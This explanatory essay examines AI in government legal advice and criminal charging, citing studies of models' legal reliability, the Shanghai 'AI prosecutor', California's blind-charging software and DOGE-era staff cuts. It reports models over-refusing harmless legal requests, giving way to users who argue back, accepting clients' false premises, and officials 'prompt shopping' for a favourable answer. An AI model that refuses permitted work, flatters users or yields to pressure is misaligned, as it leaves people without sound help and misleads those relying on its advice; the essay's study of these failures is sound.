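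A model could probably have told ministers that the bill broke a treaty, but Lewis's statement shows that they already knew. Jones, a senior official, added a public warning by giving up his job over the bill. His resignation didn't stop it by itself, since the Commons still passed it and negotiations with the EU also affected the outcome. Bush's lawyers had more effect, perhaps because he would have had to explain a mass resignation in an election year.

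A model can't resign, and an agency can quietly replace one that gives unwelcome answers. A supplier can forbid certain uses of its model, which is a little like a lawyer's refusal. But the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over such limits, so suppliers can come under pressure too.

### What government lawyers use AI for

So far AI mostly helps government lawyers with preparation. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory lists 315 AI use cases, 30.7% more than the year before, according to National Law Review. Many are unrelated to legal advice, but the department does use AI research tools from LexisNexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg, and has shown interest in piloting an AI legal assistant. FedScoop reports that it is also exploring AI that would summarise expert reports and depositions and find duplicate claims.

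These tools mainly support lawsuits. There is no public evidence that OLC uses AI to write its opinions, although AI could help draft some of them. In August 2026, for example, the office published an opinion on how a federal gun law applies to post offices. The statute and the earlier cases are public, so a model could write a useful first draft in minutes.

DOGE's deregulation tool, SweetREX, is the clearest public example of a model giving something like legal advice. Policy staff saw its recommendations before lawyers did, so a lawyer who thinks the law requires a section of a regulation that the tool marked for removal has to argue against a recommendation that colleagues may already have accepted.

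Confidential files limit which models lawyers can use. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has developed an internal language model, ChatTF, as an alternative to ChatGPT. Small models are easier to run on an office's own computers. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four of them on harmless requests and real legal documents. Telling a model that it was working in a legal role made it refuse 2 to 20 times as often, a bigger effect than a prompt designed to break its safety rules had. A lawyer who refuses is objecting to a plan, but these models were reacting to a few words in their instructions, which an office that found the refusals annoying would soon change.

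### How reliable are the answers?

Models are good at recognising obviously illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes tests in which models were given requests that plainly violated the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused over 98%. But the paper calls this ability fragile, because nothing in the requests disguised what was wrong with them. An agency head who wants an illegal plan approved will usually describe it in a way that makes the illegality harder to notice.

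The same model can reach opposite conclusions when asked a difficult legal question twice in the same words. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested leading models of the time on 500 questions from real cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments. The models sometimes sided with different parties when asked the same question again, even at the setting meant to make their answers as predictable as possible.

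Small changes in the wording of a legal question can change a model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes that turned on the ordinary meaning of a word. They worded each dispute in nine ways, keeping the facts the same. For example, one version asked whether the insurance covered the person, and another asked whether the model agreed that it didn't. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model did not give the same answer to all nine versions.

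That figure makes the best model look worse than it was. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes, and one version contained a double negative that would confuse people too. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond the basics. But an official who can choose which answer to keep needs only one of the nine to differ. Purushothama and colleagues call this practice "prompt shopping".

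They also compared the models with about 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. At best, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing that the insurance applied.

### Arguing with the model

An official who dislikes a lawyer's advice usually argues against it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to such arguments. They asked 20 models, counting different settings of the same model separately, to decide 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone, and was then given an argument for the side it had rejected.

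Sometimes Suttle and Lillis gave the model the case afresh, along with the argument. At other times they gave it its own first answer, followed by the argument as a reply from the user. In a separate test, they gave the models arguments for both sides and checked whether swapping the order changed the result.

| Model | Changed its answer when it saw the case afresh with an opposing argument | Changed its answer when the user argued back | Changed its answer when the two sides swapped order |
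|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82% | 77% | 58% |

The figures are for the higher reasoning setting of each model, except GPT-5 nano, which is shown at its lowest.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because these were hard cases and a good lawyer should change her mind when she hears a better argument. But the argument always favoured whichever side the model had rejected, so a model that switches 93% of the time is mostly agreeing with whoever spoke last. A determined official would argue with the advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave consistent answers when it saw a case afresh, but gave way more than half the time when a user argued back.

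The effect of swapping the order is less clear for the best models. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree by chance in up to about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11% in the table. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so chance would explain disagreement in only about 6% of cases, compared with the 18% that Suttle and Lillis found.

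Even a model that rarely changes its answer may do so if the official can try many arguments. If each new argument had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, ten arguments would succeed about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93^10). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model might reject every argument for a plainly illegal plan but change its answer on a doubtful one. Refusals matter a great deal in doubtful cases, such as the surveillance programme in 2004. An agency could also make a hundred attempts in an afternoon.

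An official can also assume the conclusion in the question. Suppose a White House aide asks for an opinion on a naval operation and writes that Congress has already authorised it, when that is the point in dispute. *DLawBench* (2026), which tested models in simulated legal consultations, found that they often accepted the client's version of events without question and then built legal support for it.

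False legal authorities also mislead models. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that models' accuracy on questions of European law fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as researchers added misleading material. On one measure, a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 13.4%, while a model with 8 billion scored 20.3%. Suttle and Lillis found that the largest commercial models they tested were the hardest to persuade. Size therefore probably helps more against weak arguments than against material that looks like real law.

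Newer models may well be steadier than the ones tested. The experiments also didn't test any model on the actual work of a government legal office, where the lawyer knows the agency and can ask why someone wants an opinion urgently.

### Are human lawyers harder to pressure?

Human lawyers also give way. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) approved the CIA's brutal interrogations after 2001. In Australia, some departmental lawyers looked for advice to justify Robodebt's income averaging, while others questioned it. Renan (2020), a law professor who once worked at OLC, argues that legal review inside the executive branch is better understood as one of the president's own tools, and that it was never an external check on the president.

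Recent events support her view. The Trump administration sidelined OLC for most of 2025. It appointed a new head of the office in August, as preparations began for strikes on boats near Venezuela that it accused of carrying drugs. OLC then apparently approved the strikes in a classified memo. In April 2026, OLC issued an opinion on the constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act, the law on preserving presidents' papers. A critic in Lawfare called the opinion "embarrassing" and quoted former colleagues who found it absurd.

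Lawyers who resist have also had reason to fear for their jobs. Justice Connection, a network of former Justice Department employees, estimates that the department fired more than 230 lawyers, agents and other staff in 2025, according to OPB's *How the Trump administration erased centuries of Justice Department experience* (2026). Some were apparently fired because of the cases they had worked on or because they had criticised Trump.

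Presidents can also shop among human lawyers for the answer they want. In 2011 the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel thought that American air operations in Libya had become "hostilities", which would require Congress's approval if they continued. President Obama accepted the opposite view from other government lawyers, and the New York Times reported the disagreement soon afterwards. A lawyer whose advice is passed over can still object, leak or testify, but if an official deletes a conversation with a chatbot, nobody else may know what it first advised.

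A carefully designed AI check could avoid some of this. The government could fix the wording of the question and require arguments for both sides. Suttle and Lillis found that a model's tendency to side with the user largely disappeared when it was given input from two opponents. The government could also record every attempt, so that an inspector general or a congressional committee could see if a department had asked forty times and received a favourable answer once. No such record exists of an agency head's conversations pressuring a lawyer.

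If an agency runs its own AI legal review, it can weaken the review by choosing the model, writing the opposing argument and keeping the log. HUD has already withheld documents about its AI review of regulations. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* discusses whether government AI could report abuses to Congress automatically. It predicts that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will design the AI to obey the president and keep the government's secrets.

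Human subordinates may face prosecution under a later president, and they have moral limits. Neither guarantees that they will refuse, and most lawyers probably go along with most requests. But in 2004, a few people in the right posts who were willing to resign were enough.

### Professional discipline

Government lawyers can also lose their licences. The state bars that issue them can suspend or disbar a lawyer for dishonesty or serious incompetence, which could end the lawyer's career even after the administration has left office.

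In November 2026 the Justice Department's internal ethics office revealed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible bar discipline over their use of AI. The problems included giving confidential documents to a public AI platform and misleading a judge about how AI-generated errors got into a court filing, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). The cases went to another department unit, which can make recommendations to state bars, so neither lawyer had yet lost a licence.

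*DOJ Refers 2 AUSAs For Potential Discipline Over AI Use* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department referred two assistant US attorneys, who represent the government in court, for potential discipline over their use of AI. A judge and an opposing lawyer read what these attorneys file, so somebody is likely to notice an invented case. A general counsel's opinion may stay confidential for years, and everyone who reads it may be happy with the conclusion. The threat of discipline is therefore weaker for these opinions, where a lawyer's refusal to approve an unlawful action would matter most.

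State bar oversight of Justice Department lawyers may weaken further. A proposed rule would let the attorney general ask to review complaints against the department's lawyers before state bars do, which could delay the bars' investigations, according to WKNO's *DOJ wants to shield its lawyers from outside scrutiny* (2026). The department says activists have "weaponized" bar complaints against its officials. Critics say the rule would violate a 1998 law on ethical standards for federal prosecutors.

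In May 2026 the department also sued to stop disciplinary proceedings in Washington, DC, as AP's *In new lawsuit, Justice Department challenges efforts to sanction Trump administration lawyers* (2026) reports. The suit mainly concerns Jeffrey Clark, a former official who helped with the legal effort to overturn the 2020 election. A disciplinary panel has recommended that he lose his licence. The department argues that fear of bar discipline stops lawyers from giving candid advice. That could be true of a lawyer who honestly defends an unpopular view, but the same fear gives lawyers a reason to refuse when a superior asks them to approve something illegal.

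If the department succeeds, more of the work will fall to its own ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, which received over a thousand complaints in fiscal 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. But Reuters found that shrinking staffs and fear of political retribution had largely sidelined the department's two internal watchdogs.

The November referrals also concerned fairly easy cases, since leaking a document and misleading a judge are misconduct with or without AI. It would be much harder to discipline a lawyer who asked an approved model for an opinion, kept prompting it until it produced the conclusion they wanted, checked that every citation was real and signed the result.

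## Are prosecutors' charging decisions being automated?

Unlike confidential legal advice, a criminal charge is soon examined by a judge and a defence lawyer. A decision not to charge is harder to check, because usually nobody outside the prosecutor's office sees the file.

Some prosecutors already use AI to read evidence, and in parts of China it drafts indictments and recommends sentences. Governments have fully automated the charging decision only for minor offences such as speeding, mostly by changing the law so that no prosecutor has to decide.

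### What a prosecutor decides

Suppose police in London arrest a 19-year-old who took £60 of baby formula from a supermarket and pushed a guard on her way out. The prosecutor first asks whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, which is the test in England. The answer depends partly on whether the guard will testify and whether the camera caught the push.

The prosecutor then chooses the offence. Theft carries a maximum of seven years in prison. Using force in order to steal is robbery, which carries a maximum of life. The prosecutor may have just two seconds of video to judge whether she pushed the guard to escape with the formula or only because he grabbed her arm.

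Finally, the prosecutor asks whether prosecuting would serve the public interest. If the suspect has no criminal record and the shop got the formula back, it may not, even though she is plainly guilty of something.

Charging decisions often determine the outcome of a case. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than one in a thousand defendants in public prosecutions since 2010. For most suspects there, the prosecutor's review is the last realistic chance to avoid a conviction.

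### Refusing to charge, and refusing to drop a case

Police can arrest someone on thin evidence, but for most serious crimes they need a prosecutor's agreement to take that person to trial. A president or minister who wants an opponent tried needs it too. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the US attorney in eastern Virginia, left under pressure from Trump after his office reportedly found too little evidence to charge Letitia James, New York's attorney general. His replacement, who had never prosecuted a case, obtained indictments of Letitia James and James Comey, who had refused to certify the surveillance programme in 2004. A judge dismissed both indictments in November because the government had appointed the replacement unlawfully.

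A prosecutor can also refuse to end a case. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery and taking illegal foreign campaign donations. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, a senior Justice Department official and former defence lawyer for Trump, ordered them to drop the charges. He wrote that the department had made this decision without assessing the strength of the evidence, and argued that the case was keeping Adams from helping with immigration enforcement.

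Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, refused to drop the case. She told the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help on immigration in return for a dismissal, which they denied, and she resigned on 13 February. Bove moved the case to the department's anti-corruption section in Washington, but the section's leaders resigned too. By 14 February, when Bove and two other lawyers signed the motion to dismiss it, at least seven prosecutors had resigned over the order.

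In April, Judge Dale Ho dismissed the case permanently. The department had wanted to be able to revive it, and Ho thought this would make the mayor's freedom appear to depend on his cooperation on immigration.

The prosecutors delayed the motion by four days and put enough on the record for a judge to see what the government was asking him to approve, though they didn't save the case. A language model could have drafted the motion in a minute, but the administration still needed a lawyer willing to sign it.

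### Reading the evidence

AI is furthest along in case preparation, largely because prosecutors now receive more video than they can watch. Sim Gill, the district attorney in Salt Lake County, Utah, said in October 2026 that if five officers spend 45 minutes at a call, their body cameras record nearly four hours of footage. His office uses AI to make searchable transcripts and find the relevant moments, which a prosecutor then watches. According to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, Gill said the office doesn't use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions.

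This seems a sensible place to stop, though the software still has some influence over the decision. A transcript search can find a threat, but it may miss a suspect silently raising his hands. American prosecutors have to give the defence evidence that helps the accused, which they can't do if nobody noticed it. The office could check for missed evidence by having someone watch all the footage in a random sample of cases.

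Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo report in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that some prosecutors' offices already use AI to draft charging documents, and that companies advertise a first draft of potential charges and promise to turn a day's work into an hour's. These drafts are nominally preparation, but they also recommend charges and can get facts wrong. *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, in The New Atlantis, warns of models that refer to body camera footage when the police had only a dashboard camera.

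It is harder to tell what federal prosecutors do with AI. National Law Review points out that the Justice Department's list of 315 AI uses doesn't show what happens in the 94 US attorneys' offices, which handle most federal cases. A prosecutor there may have to wait for the department to buy a tool, approve its security and train staff, while a large defence firm can license one for a single case.

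The FBI's use of AI to sort threats may affect which cases prosecutors see, because a tip that the software ranks too low may never reach them. The bureau's director, Kash Patel, said in September 2026 that this use had risen by 605% in 18 months, though that figure depends heavily on how little the bureau used AI before.

### The Shanghai "AI prosecutor"

The best-known attempt to automate charging comes from Pudong, a district of Shanghai. Chen's *Chinese scientists develop AI ‘prosecutor’ that can press its own charges* (South China Morning Post, 2021) reported that a machine could file a charge with more than 97% accuracy. Science and Technology Daily (2022), a Chinese newspaper, repeated the figure and made the much bigger claim that the machine judges whether a person is guilty.

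The figure comes from a paper in the Chinese journal *Management Review* by the program's developers, led by Shi Yong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They trained the program on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of Chen's article. The program picks out 1,000 features from a written description of a case and proposes one of eight common charges, such as theft, fraud or dangerous driving.

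There are good reasons to doubt the headlines' interpretation of the 97% figure. A person writes the case description, and a description such as "the suspect took the phone from the victim's bag" already largely identifies the offence as theft. Choosing between eight common offences is also much easier than deciding whether to charge anybody. Chen doesn't report how many of the 17,000 cases ended without a charge, and a program trained on few such cases can't learn when not to charge someone. There also seems to have been no independent test.

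The program may not have spread far either. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) uses other systems as its main examples of AI in prosecution. One in Jiangsu province drafts indictments, interrogation outlines and sentencing recommendations. It also tracks each prosecutor's cases and produces performance results that can count towards promotion, so prosecutors may be reluctant to depart from its drafts.

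### Do prosecutors defer to the machine?

Shanghai has a separate and much more widely used system called 206. It compares a new case with past ones and recommends a sentence to prosecutors, who in China propose sentences to the judge. Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) found that cases took 23% less time with the system's help. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

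The time saved is plausible, although prosecutors may use the system more often in simple cases. The higher acceptance rate is weaker evidence of quality because judges use 206 too, so some of the agreement may come from judges and prosecutors seeing the same number.

Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors who saw the system's figure first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts justified a different one. Some prosecutors show the prediction to suspects while negotiating a guilty plea. Defence lawyers can't use the system, and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it.

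Research elsewhere suggests that people don't always defer to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, and several studies of real courts in which officials often overrode the recommendation. But overriding the advice doesn't always improve decisions. In one study of sentencing, judges' departures from the advice varied with the defendant's race, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

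The difference may come from how much work it takes to disagree. A judge who overrides a risk score only has to issue a different order, while a prosecutor who rejects a complete draft indictment has to write another one. Wu and Lin suggest having officials record their own view before they see the machine's output, which would at least show how often the output changes their minds.

### Comparing models with real decisions

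Lu and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between AI and prosecutors' choices. They collected 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors, covering 190 charges, and removed sentences that revealed the outcome. They asked seven models to sort each case into one of four outcomes. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (1 is perfect).

| What the prosecutor decided | Best score among the seven models | Score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model |
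|---|---|---|
| Prosecute | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Drop the case because the evidence is insufficient | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Drop the case because the conduct isn't criminal or the law excludes liability | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Drop the case at the prosecutor's discretion, although the suspect is guilty | 0.58 | 0.11 |

GPT-OSS-20B got about 84% of cases right, only three percentage points behind the best model, but it did so by recommending prosecution nearly every time. It almost never spotted a case with too little evidence. Anyone claiming 97% accuracy for such a program should therefore also report how many wrongly accused people it would have let go.

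Even the best models did poorly on discretionary decisions to drop a case. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.58, and giving models longer to reason didn't reliably help. The low scores may partly reflect reasonable disagreement between prosecutors about whether to forgive a first offence. The models also worked from facts that prosecutors had written up after making their decision. Newer models may score higher, but the low scores make sense because a case file contains much more about what the suspect did than about reasons to drop the case.

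Pulvino and colleagues found a similar tilt in the United States. They gave a widely used ChatGPT model real police reports about common low-level offences and had it write more than 140,000 legal memos. They expected to find racial bias, but the more basic problem was what they call a "prosecutorial default bias". This is especially worrying in low-level cases, because a busy prosecutor has only a few minutes for each file and may never ask whether the case is worth bringing.

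### Offences that no prosecutor weighs

Governments automate the decision when an offence can be established without judgment. A speed camera records the car's speed and number plate, and the law sets the fine, so ordinary Dutch speeding cases no longer go through prosecutors.

Britain has legislated for criminal convictions with no judge involved. Under section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, a person accused of certain minor offences can receive an electronic notice offering an automatic online conviction. Someone who intends to plead guilty can choose to accept the conviction and a standard penalty on a website. According to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, the Ministry of Justice insisted that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", because regulations would fix the penalty for each offence in advance. The ministry is right about how the penalty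 is set, but most people would still call this an automatic sentence.

The government first proposed automatic online convictions in a 2017 bill, which fell when an election was called, according to JUSTICE's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Part 2 Criminal Procedure HoL Second Reading* (2022). Section 3 of the 2022 Act, which provides for them, has been in force since November 2023 under *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023*. But no one can be convicted under it until ministers specify the offences and penalties, and there is no clear public evidence that any court has used it.

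Rail fare evasion was one of the offences the ministry had in mind, and lawyers objected to that choice. A passenger who bought the wrong ticket by mistake may have a defence, but could easily click "guilty" to end the matter. The existing process isn't much of a safeguard, though, even with a human approving every conviction. Magistrates convicted tens of thousands of rail passengers under a fast-track paper procedure that train companies had no power to use. England's chief magistrate declared the first of those prosecutions void in August 2024.

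The online system would automate the court's part of the case, but the train company would still decide whom to accuse. A passenger seeking leniency would therefore have to get it from the company.

### Hiding race from the prosecutor

California uses AI in charging to keep information from the prosecutor. A 2022 law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with race, names and skin colour removed. Removing these details by hand would cost too much, so the state encourages offices to use software.

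The idea grew out of a pilot that Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) describe in *Blind Justice*. Their program masked felony reports at a large district attorney's office. A prosecutor read the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision, then read the full file and made a final one, explaining any change in writing. The masking worked fairly well, but it didn't substantially change how often prosecutors charged people of any race. The office had shown little sign of bias beforehand, so the pilot couldn't show whether masking would help in offices with more bias. Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* lists San Francisco and Yolo County as the places that tried the program.

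The current version, bc2, uses a language model, GPT-4.1, which can usually tell whether "black" describes a suspect or a car, and whether "will" is a name or a verb. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) report in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that California offices used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In early 2025, 29 of the state's 58 counties said they used bc2, 17 said they used something else, five admitted they weren't complying with the law, and seven didn't reply.

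Walia and colleagues tested bc2, the software they built, on 1,067 police reports from around the country. In 3.3% of the reports, it missed something that the law requires offices to remove. An outside test would be welcome because they were testing their own software. Their standard was strict, though, since one missed name in a long report counted as a failure.

They also tested how well the redactions the law requires hide a suspect's race. Given two reports from the same county, one about a white suspect and one about a suspect who isn't white, a random guess would identify which is which half the time. A statistical model with access to the full reports would be right about 82% of the time. With only the legally required redactions, it would still be right 70% of the time, mainly because addresses and neighbourhoods remain. Removing those as well, as bc2 does, cuts this to 63%. With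 only the alleged offence and a few other basic facts, the model would be right about 53% of the time. An experienced local prosecutor might guess better or worse than the model.

None of this shows whether blinding makes charging fairer, but a randomised trial should help. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) registered the trial's design, which was to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to either masked or ordinary review. The trial would compare charging rates for Black and Hispanic suspects with those for everyone else. It would also check whether masking led prosecutors to charge more people overall, for instance because a suspect without a name attracts less sympathy. The trial had finished by September 2026, but Walia and colleagues gave no results. It had an estimated 81% chance of detecting the effect if blinding removed nearly all of a gap of 2.75 percentage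 points, so it could easily miss a smaller effect, and a null result would not rule one out.

Hiding a suspect's race from prosecutors could also do harm. *Justice without Sight*, a critique of the California law, cites Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 North Carolina cases. When prosecutors blamed racial disparities on bias, Black defendants with criminal records in their cases went to prison less often than similar white defendants. Those prosecutors may have been correcting for unfair earlier convictions, which they couldn't do without knowing a suspect's race.

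Still, bc2 leaves much more of the decision to the prosecutor than a system like 206 does. The prosecutor has to form a view before reading the full file, and the office records that view.

### Consistency, backlogs and biased records

The case for giving software a larger role is strongest in overloaded offices. A suspect may wait months for a decision, sometimes in jail, and a tool that saves a quarter of the time on each file could shorten that wait. Software can also treat similar cases alike. It shouldn't matter which prosecutor opens our 19-year-old's file, but at present that sometimes determines whether she gets a warning or a robbery charge.

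Even a program that makes charging decisions consistently can only be as fair as the police reports it relies on. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, found that introducing police body cameras across North Carolina cut Black people's incarceration rate by 10.5%. This was probably because some police reports had been misleading, and prosecutors became more sceptical once they could compare reports with video. A model trained on cases from before the cameras would have learned to treat those reports as accurate. Deleting the suspect's race from the reports wouldn't help, because a false claim such as "he became aggressive" would remain in the text.

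AI could give prosecutors a reason to doubt an officer's account by finding the relevant minute of footage, but it could also make it easier to accept that account without checking it, by turning it into a draft charge.

The loss of mercy is harder to measure. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, though it had influenced the judges. The model's approach may be better for an appeal on a point of law, but it is poorly suited to the public interest test, under which prosecutors consider things like a suspect's age, illness or remorse.

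### Which charges go first?

The first charging decisions to be automated are for offences with a fixed penalty, evidence that comes almost entirely from a camera or database, and little or no question of intent. Speeding and parking offences already meet these criteria, and fare evasion and driving without insurance nearly do. These offences are also very common, so automating them would bring substantial savings. Simple drug possession, drink-driving and shoplifting will probably come next, but with software recommending the charge and a prosecutor approving it. Cases that depend on whether to believe a witness, such as most allegations of rape, will probably take much longer.

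Politically sensitive cases have none of the features that make automation worthwhile. An office may see only a few a year, so automating them would save almost nothing, and they tend to raise questions that earlier cases don't answer. A judge may also want to ask the government's lawyer about its motives, as Ho asked Bove about the Adams case. In countries where prosecutors are supposed to be independent, ministers benefit from being able to say someone else made the decision, but few people would believe them if it came from a program the ministry ran. A government that wants a particular decision can get it much faster by finding a more willing prosecutor than by automating, as the Virginia cases show.

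But not every political case is famous. One of the eight charges that the Pudong program can propose is "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that Chinese authorities often use against dissent. If a state charges thousands of ordinary critics, software would suit that work as well as it suits any other high-volume function.

The law will probably keep charging decisions for everyday crimes with a person for a long time. The Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a regional legal institute, says in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* that AI must never fully automate or replace decisions the law gives to prosecutors, including charging. But an office could follow that rule even if its prosecutors approved every charge the software drafted. To find out whether this was happening, someone would have to compare the charges the software proposed with the ones prosecutors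 filed, and researchers can rarely get even the equivalent data on charges police recommend. A recent study of how prosecutors handle police recommendations had to rely on 414 case files from a single unnamed county, according to ELS Blog's *Charging "Handoffs" Between Police and Prosecutors* (2026).

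## Do governments automate the offices that are cheapest to replace or the ones that resist them?

Governments automated speeding fines long before anyone considered automating the prosecution of a mayor, as we would expect if they mainly want to save money. But a leader might also want software because it would do things that a reluctant official won't. So far there is more evidence that governments automate to save money, and leaders who wanted obedience have mostly looked for compliant officials.

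### The choice as a sum

On the cost hypothesis, governments first automate offices with many similar files, routine steps and a large wage bill. On the motive hypothesis, they first automate offices whose staff can refuse, because leaders gain the most from removing them. A leader who cared about both would compare offices with a sum like this:

net value = wages saved + value of refusals removed − expected errors − cost of change − political cost

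The value of removing refusals is how much the leader would pay to stop officials from blocking plans. The cost of change includes software, connecting it to old systems, and redundancy pay. Political backlash includes strikes, bad press and hostile hearings.

In this invented example, AI could replace 200 benefits clerks who cost $80,000 a year each, or 10 government lawyers who cost $200,000 a year each.

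| Invented figures, in $ million over five years | Benefits-processing unit | Legal counsel's office |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 80 | 10 |
| Expected errors | −20 | −15 |
| Cost of change | −25 | −3 |
| Political cost | −5 | −12 |
| Total before counting refusals | 30 | −20 |

Benefits clerks can turn down a claimant but can rarely stop a minister, so suppose that removing their refusals is worth nothing to the leader. The leader would then automate the benefits unit and keep the lawyers, unless removing the lawyers' refusals is worth more than $20 million. Above that amount, automating the legal office is also worthwhile, but the leader would automate it before the benefits unit only if removing those refusals is worth more than $50 million.

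Leaders may not care much about errors, since governments paid for those of Robodebt and MiDAS years later. If the leader ignores errors completely, the legal office becomes worth automating at just $5 million. But the value at which it becomes a better choice than the benefits unit rises only slightly, from $50 million to $55 million, because ignoring errors also makes the benefits unit more attractive to automate.

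### Would AI staff make government more obedient?

*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) suggests why refusals could matter a lot. A president's order often has no real effect until civil servants change what they do, and they slow change down because there are so many of them and most outlast any president. Replacing tens of thousands of people is a huge undertaking, while changing an AI system's instructions would be much simpler. A leader could change a single prompt to make a welfare programme favour one group or to turn a regulator's attention away from a particular company. Schneier and Sanders accept that this could also help a new government do what its voters wanted.

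A law professor and two leaders of the Institute for Law and AI make a related argument in Lawfare. They expect AI to serve as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, applying his preferences to decisions at every level of government. They also worry that software could act before a court could stop it, and that it might be impossible to prove the government was behind an act such as hacking a rival politician. They present this as a hypothesis about what will happen without new safeguards, and some of them want AI to have a large role in government.

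These arguments depend on officials who would otherwise resist. Some do, as David Lebryk did at the Treasury. But most civil servants handle claims and permits that presidents have no opinion about, so replacing them would remove very little resistance.

Schneier and Sanders are right that a change to software can affect every case at once, as Robodebt's averaging formula did. But a president who wanted to cut off one group's benefits would still need a few engineers and managers to write and install the instruction, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. The number of people who have to cooperate might fall from thousands to a dozen, and a dozen people are much easier to replace.

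It is less clear that the software would always obey. Most models refuse plainly illegal requests, and many give in when a user argues with them. A benefits agent that a minister can redirect with one sentence might also give in to a claimant who argues well. This objection will weaken if newer models follow their owners' instructions more reliably.

Software won't leak to a newspaper, but it can leave better evidence than a human subordinate does. The court that ruled on the cancelled humanities grants could read the question DOGE had asked ChatGPT, whereas a spoken order leaves no such record. Although the government can delete logs or refuse to release them, a leader with something to hide may still prefer a loyal person to software.

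A government that relies on AI staff also depends on the companies that supply them. Schneier and Sanders point out that these companies can change a model's biases without outsiders noticing, and presumably a president might not notice either. They also think the companies are vulnerable to political pressure and have commercial reasons to please whoever is in power. Lawfare lists government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards among worrying recent trends. If such pressure usually works, the supplier is a weak check on the government. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government can't take a supplier's cooperation for granted.

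### Did the 2025 cuts follow politics or routine work?

There doesn't seem to be a study of whether governments adopt AI faster in offices that resist them. The closest evidence is about the staff cuts that began in the United States in 2025, but an agency can lose half its staff without automating anything.

On 20 February 2025, a month after DOGE began work, the Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica posted an analysis of which agencies had faced layoffs. Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* reproduces it with slightly updated data on 118 agencies. Each agency has an ideology score from −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative), based on how more than 1,500 federal executives rated agencies in an earlier survey. A regression estimates how the chance of layoffs varied with ideology among agencies with similar budgets and staff numbers.

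An agency that was one point more liberal was 21 percentage points more likely to have had layoffs, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Staff numbers made no clear difference. An agency with twice the budget was about 4 percentage points more likely to have had layoffs.

Bonica wrote that the firings "have nothing to do with" efficiency, according to ZME Science. That claim is too strong because his regression includes no measure of efficiency. Ideology, staff and budget together explain only about 27% of the variation in which agencies had layoffs. The analysis also treats an agency that lost 20 people the same as one that lost 2,000.

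Another omission is how many probationary employees each agency had. If liberal-leaning agencies had recently hired more people, dismissing whoever was easiest to fire would have produced some of the same pattern.

Later figures also suggest that politics mattered. According to GAO, staff fell by about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security and by more than 45% at the Department of Education. Pew Research Center found that USAID shrank by 92.4% in 2025. *Year-end data reveals extent of Trump’s agency purges* (Bravender, 2026) reports that the main energy and environmental agencies lost about 16% of their staff in Trump's first year back in office. American University (2026) puts the loss for the whole government at about 10%.

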